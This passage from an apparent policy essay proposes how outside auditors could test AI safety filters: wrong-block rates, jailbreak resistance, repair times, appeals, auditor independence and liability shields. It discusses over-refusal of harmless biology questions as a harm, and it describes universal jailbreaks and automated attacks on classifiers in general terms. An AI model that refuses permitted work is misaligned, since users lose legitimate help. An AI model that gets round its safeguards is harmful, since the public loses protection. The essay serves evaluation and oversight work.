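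Procedural rules alone are not enough, since a company can document its decisions well and still make bad ones. The British accreditation scheme is especially exposed to this problem because it grades evidence without setting an acceptable error rate. Where the evidence is good enough, a regulator could add a few numerical floors to the procedural rules, such as one for resistance to attacks that are already public, and revise them every few months. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could provide one such floor, but it would need a matching limit on wrong refusals.

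### Which rules protect the wrongly blocked user

The rules for platforms treat wrong blocks as an injury to someone, while the rules for AI developers hardly mention them.

| Rule | Missed harm | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Platforms act on notices, and very large ones reduce risks from illegal content | Reasons for each decision, free complaints, staff involvement, outside review, published reversals |
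| Ofcom's hash-matching measure | Services compare uploads with known abusive images | Services weigh false positives, check a share of matches by hand and correct bad hashes |
| UK minimum standards of accuracy | Developers show that the software detects the content | Developers report the false positive rate, with no maximum |
| EU code for advanced AI models | Safeguards resist jailbreaks, with a margin for failure | A recital favours precise safeguards |
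| State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers publish and follow a safety plan and report serious incidents | No specific duty |

The example in the EU code's recital is almost exactly the problem that has troubled Anthropic's users. The recital encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and notes that this takes more technical effort than a less targeted method. But it creates no right to complain about wrong refusals and no duty to count them. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked without breaching any commitment about false positives, because the code contains none.

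The difference is partly justified. When a platform deletes a post, it silences someone in public, and European judges regard that as a restriction on a fundamental right. A user whose request is refused by a chatbot can often ask a competing one or look in a book. This argument weakens as people come to depend on AI models for their work, and it does not apply to a user who loses an account along with months of stored conversations.

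If TikTok's filter removes a video about nerve agents posted by a toxicologist in Lyon, she is entitled to a reason, human involvement in deciding any complaint, and a hearing before an outside body. The AI Act's code gives her none of these rights if she asks an AI model about the same chemistry and its filter refuses.

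## How an audit of an AI safety filter could work

Current rules mostly leave developers to measure their own filters. In an audit, an outsider would test the product and inspect the company's records, but there is no agreed way to do this. When people feared in June 2026 that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, US officials "improvised", according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. SecureBio attributes this to the lack of any durable system for evaluating such models.

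Researchers have proposed most of the parts of such an audit. Together, their proposals suggest an audit that checks how often the filter blocks harmless content or allows harmful content, how those errors vary by user group and subject, how well the filter resists attack, how quickly faults are fixed, how appeals are handled, and whether the filter tested is the one in use.

### From red-team hours to a claim about risk

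A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), presents one for an imaginary AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase expected harm above a set threshold. The safety case considers attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

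The developer supports the claim in four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what such an attacker would ask.
2. A red team tries to get answers. The developer records how long each member spends on this and how many requests succeed.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test but learn when they would have lost them, and a separate team measures how hard it is to get a new one.
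4. A calculation called an uplift model converts the attackers' extra time into a change in expected harm.

In simplified form, the last step uses this formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A filter reduces an attacker's chance of success by using up their time. Someone who would give up after 20 weeks, and who spends 15 of them on jailbreaks, has only 5 weeks left to work on the weapon.

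The table uses invented figures. There are five attempts a year, each attacker gives up after 20 weeks, and each successful attempt causes $1 billion of harm. With the assistant's help, each week of useful work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success.

| Situation | Weeks of useful work | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 0.5% | $25 million | None |
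| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 4% | $200 million | $175 million |
| Assistant with a filter | 5 | 1% | $50 million | $25 million |
| Same filter after a new jailbreak appears | 10 | 2% | $100 million | $75 million |

If the threshold were $30 million of added harm, the filter would pass until the new jailbreak appeared.

The dollar figures are as uncertain as those in the Hand formula, since nobody knows how many people will try. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model. The fraction of added harm that the filter removes is more reliable. In the example, it is six sevenths whether there are 5 attempts a year or 50. An auditor can check much of the evidence for that fraction by testing the filter, but has to rely on threat experts for the number of attempts.

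Testing continues after release, and the developer gives itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access if the risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that needs only a few answers or a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

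The weakest part of the example is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. But an internal software setting switched off Anthropic's weapons filters on its contractors' platforms, so an auditor should start with this claim.

The main claim also leaves out wrong blocks. A developer could satisfy it by refusing every question about biology.

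### A common standard for biological misuse

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a more general process, also aimed at preventing misuse. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists those safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether all this is sufficient. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it.

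GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* covers both errors. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research organisation. It makes seven recommendations under four principles:

- **Comparability (1 and 2):** Developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with false positive rates on harmless prompts. They also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model does then.
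- **Deployment (3):** They report separately on each major form in which they offer the model, since safeguards differ between products and access tiers.
- **Change (4 and 5):** They specify how the safeguards must improve as the model becomes more useful to an attacker, and how they reassess them after new findings.
- **Scientific use (6 and 7):** They offer wider access to vetted researchers, with extra oversight if they relax the model's restrictions.

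Suitable benchmarks are starting to appear. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents one that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology prompts while still answering harmless ones. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces an early version of an industry benchmark for jailbreaks.

An audit should report on each deployment separately because the right balance between blocking threats and allowing research depends on the users. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent. The models failed to recognise many disguised threats and refused a significant amount of routine research. The paper concludes that an open consumer assistant "should not be held to the same standard" as a restricted platform for verified life scientists. It found no consensus on how much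 research is worth giving up for safety because refusal rates varied so much between providers, so a court would not find an industry custom on that question.

GovAI recommends what developers should report and do but doesn't set a pass mark. It only sketches how an evaluator might combine the results into overall "safeguard levels".

### How many harmless exchanges to check

A regulator might allow a filter to block at most 0.05% of harmless exchanges. To test this, an auditor takes a random sample of *n* harmless exchanges and finds that the filter blocked none of them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to this equation:

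(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample is clean, the auditor can divide 3 by the sample size to get an upper limit on the true rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a clean sample of 6,000, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.05%.

A good filter could easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.025%, half the limit, would make 1.5 errors on average in 6,000 exchanges, so it would usually make at least one and fail. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer to the developer and gives the public the same assurance.

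| Wrong blocks allowed | Harmless exchanges needed | Chance that a filter with a true rate of 0.025% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 31% |
| 5 | 21,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 33,900 | 77% |

Even the largest of these samples is small for a service with millions of exchanges. Auditors would also have little to read, because only blocked exchanges can be false positives.

The arithmetic holds only if the exchanges are independent. If 60 customers each supply 100 nearly identical messages, the auditor has closer to 60 observations than 6,000, and a clean result shows only that the rate is below about 5%.

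The auditor needs a separate sample from each group to find out whether biologists or security engineers face more errors. Testing 20 groups against the 0.05% limit would take at least 120,000 exchanges. If all 20 had true error rates exactly at the limit, about one would still produce an error-free sample by chance. A looser limit is easier to check in a small profession, since 300 error-free exchanges are enough to show a rate below 1%.

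### Finding the misses

Random samples are almost useless for measuring misses because harmful exchanges are so rare. In the invented service from the first section, the filter misses 5 harmful exchanges among almost 10 million that it lets through, so an auditor reading these at random would have to read about 2 million to find one. An auditor who read 6,000 and found no misses could conclude only that the filter had missed fewer than about 5,000, which is far more than the 100 harmful exchanges the service received.

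An auditor can look for the filter's misses where they are most likely. A second, more sensitive detector could rank the exchanges that the filter let through, and people could read the most suspicious few thousand. Anthropic's self-assessment tool might serve as the second detector, although the auditor would not find anything that both systems overlooked.

Auditors can also send harmful test requests from ordinary accounts, much as researchers tested Content ID by uploading music whose legal status they knew. If the filter stops all 300 of 300 test requests, it probably misses less than 1% of requests of that kind.

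### Attackers don't choose at random

That 1% applies only to requests like the planted ones, and an attacker will look for different ones. Suppose a filter fails on one in a million ways of wording a request. A random test of 6,000 wordings would find no failure 99.4% of the time. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about 660,000 queries. That many random wordings would have a 48% chance of including a failure, and a real attack does better because each response guides the next attempt. Once attackers find a wording that works, they can keep using it and share it.

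*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. An auditor who tried only random combinations of known techniques would greatly overestimate how safe those models were.

Auditors have to describe a filter's resistance to attack by how much time, skill or money it takes to get past it. For the result to be useful, they would also specify who attacked the filter, for how long, with what accounts and information, and what counted as success. Without these details, readers can't interpret a finding that no jailbreak was found.

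Even if a team finds no jailbreak in 500 hours, the rule of three shows only that such a team would probably need more than 167 hours on average to find one. That calculation assumes the chance of success is the same in every hour, which is unrealistic for an attack like AISI's that takes months to develop but is cheap to run.

The result also applies only to the version the team attacked. A new model, a different threshold or a retrained filter can introduce a weakness, so the developer has to repeat the attack tests after each change. A small standard set of attacks could run automatically after every update, and expert teams could return for major releases.

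### How much an auditor needs to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- **AL1, black-box:** Evaluators send prompts and read answers, with minimal information about the system.
- **AL2, grey-box:** They also see some of the model's internal activity and get substantial information about it.
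- **AL3, white-box:** They have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it, and get comprehensive information.

Black-box access can be enough to measure a filter's contribution if the developer lets evaluators compare results with the filter on and off. Ordinary customer access is much less useful, because query limits may prevent testers from collecting a large enough sample. Evaluators may also have too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

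An audit also has to examine the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Prompts and answers with filters on and off, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
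| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

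Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

A filter audit probably needs at least AAL-2, because most of the evidence about appeals, repairs and errors in live use is in internal records, and auditors at AAL-1 largely accept the company's statements without checking them. The cost would be modest for a leading developer but heavy for a start-up. This is a reason to require less of companies whose models can do less damage.

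### Is the tested filter the one in use?

An audit of a safety filter could use several requirements from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities. The standard requires a report to name the exact model version, list the safeguards that were active, and give the number of test runs and the uncertainty in the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Volkswagen's deliberate manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars to explain why AI developers need strict standards for reporting safety tests.

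A deployed filter can also differ from the one that was tested even when the company is honest. One cause is what Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift," in which a company relaxes a threshold, swaps a classifier or changes which model handles a request after the audit, so the audit no longer describes the product. They also warn against examining only the most visible product while a riskier version runs elsewhere.

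At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the audited model with those of the deployed one. For filters, they could add a simpler check. They would get a list of every channel for using the model, including channels for contractors, business customers and staff, and send a plainly forbidden request through each. This would have revealed Anthropic's inactive filters in an afternoon if the list had included the contractors' platforms. Auditors at this level would still depend on the company for a complete list.

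### Timing repairs and rechecking appeals

To measure how quickly a developer repairs its filter, an auditor could anonymously report a working jailbreak through the public channel and record when the developer acknowledges, grades and fixes it. The auditor could then check the developer's log of earlier reports to see whether that response was typical. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks in each model.

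Repair speed alone is a poor target because a developer can quickly stop almost any jailbreak by blocking far more requests. The auditor should therefore repeat the false positive test after any repair. The July 2026 repair to Fable 5, for example, caused it to block more harmless requests.

For appeals, the auditor could have independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original result. The sample should include people who never appealed. This would greatly narrow the range of estimates for the number of wrongful bans at Anthropic. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen bans from the first half of 2026 were wrong, the true share would probably be between about 4% and 7%, or roughly 400,000 to 750,000 of the 11.4 million banned accounts.

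Reviewers would need to read private conversations, so they would have to work under strict confidentiality, preferably on the company's secure systems. They would also disagree about some cases, and the audit report should state how often.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If the developer picks and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

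They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

Complete independence is hard to achieve because the field is small, and many of the people who can break a frontier model's filter have worked for its developer or tested its products, as FAR.AI had done for Anthropic. Banning everyone with such ties might leave too few competent auditors. A regulator could instead keep a list of accredited auditors, assign them to developers, and charge the developers a standard fee. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could no longer reward lenient auditors with repeat business.

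### Publishing results without helping attackers

A full audit report would be useful to criminals. Even without working prompts, a finding that a filter resists biology attacks for seven hours but fraud attacks for only ten minutes would show attackers where to start. Charnock and colleagues point out that giving auditors access to a filter's classifiers is also a risk, because the auditors could discover ways around them that would help attackers if leaked.

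Most of the proposals would give different readers different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and would publish a summary or redacted version. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the public report.

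False positive rates, appeal results and repair times reveal little about how to beat a filter, so there is seldom a good reason to withhold them. Attack results need more care, so the auditor could wait to publish the hours and skills an attack required, and the criteria for success, until the developer has fixed the weakness or a set period has passed. Without that time limit, a developer could keep a bad result secret by never fixing the problem.

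Holding some attacks back also keeps the test meaningful, as FAR.AI did with some of its own. If developers knew every attack in advance, they could train their filters to pass the test without making them much better at stopping other attacks.

### A liability shield for certified developers

Audits are expensive and can be embarrassing, so developers need a reason to accept them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers with protection from lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one and undergo an audit every year. While certified, it would be immune from all tort claims, including negligence, over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

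The shield would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence (carelessness far worse than ordinary negligence). It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, or claims under consumer protection statutes, so state attorneys general could still sue over misleading safety promises.

Ball compares AI to telephone and electricity networks, whose owners generally aren't liable when customers use them to commit crimes. He also thinks judges and juries lack the expertise to write the first standards for AI, and would have to base them on whichever cases came before them. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the compensation awarded in tort litigation, compared with 85% under an American scheme for vaccine injuries.

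The comparison with telephones is unconvincing for filters because AI developers already check requests, whereas a telephone company doesn't check each call to decide whether to connect it. The argument about expertise is better. A jury could easily mistake 500 hours of testing without a breach for proof that a filter takes 500 hours to beat, but a specialist certifier should not make that mistake.

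Private bodies that compete for customers may do so by being lenient. Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the shield from every developer it had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff come from the AI industry. But officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if careful developers would also lose their protection. Ball calls the penalty blunt and reserves it for serious misconduct. A smaller penalty, such as a fine, would probably be a more credible threat.

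Standards could also go out of date while the shield remains in force. Ball expects competition between certifiers to produce better methods, but a yearly audit is too slow to keep up with new attacks. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. A shield could likewise lapse if, for instance, the developer left a confirmed universal jailbreak unfixed for more than a month.

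The most serious objection is that victims could go uncompensated, because the person who misused the model often can't pay and the shield would protect the defendant who can. The vaccine scheme that Ball cites compensates people through a separate process, but his proposal includes no equivalent. Legislators could add a compensation fund paid for by certified developers.

The shield would also make the most difference when the developer was at fault. A careful developer whose filter failed to stop a new attack would probably win an ordinary negligence case without the shield. But under Ball's plan, a developer that had left its filter switched off by mistake would escape liability, unless the mistake amounted to gross negligence.

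Ball offers a weaker alternative, a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the victim could try to prove otherwise. Legislators could apply this to every claim, or only to disasters above a threshold such as $500 million of property damage. He warns that some companies might then decline to join. But the presumption fits the limits of auditing better than full immunity does, because even a good audit examines only a sample of a company's systems, and a victim may later find a problem in one that wasn't examined.

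Such liability limits are already politically contentious. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill, which its spokesperson called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount.

Ball's plan would also do little for users whose harmless requests a filter blocks. He wants certifiers to concentrate on physical injury and property loss, and wants the law to exclude other considerations. A developer could then earn its shield by passing the attack tests while refusing most questions from toxicologists. To prevent this, the certificate would need a limit on false positives, measured separately for the professions the filter is most likely to obstruct.
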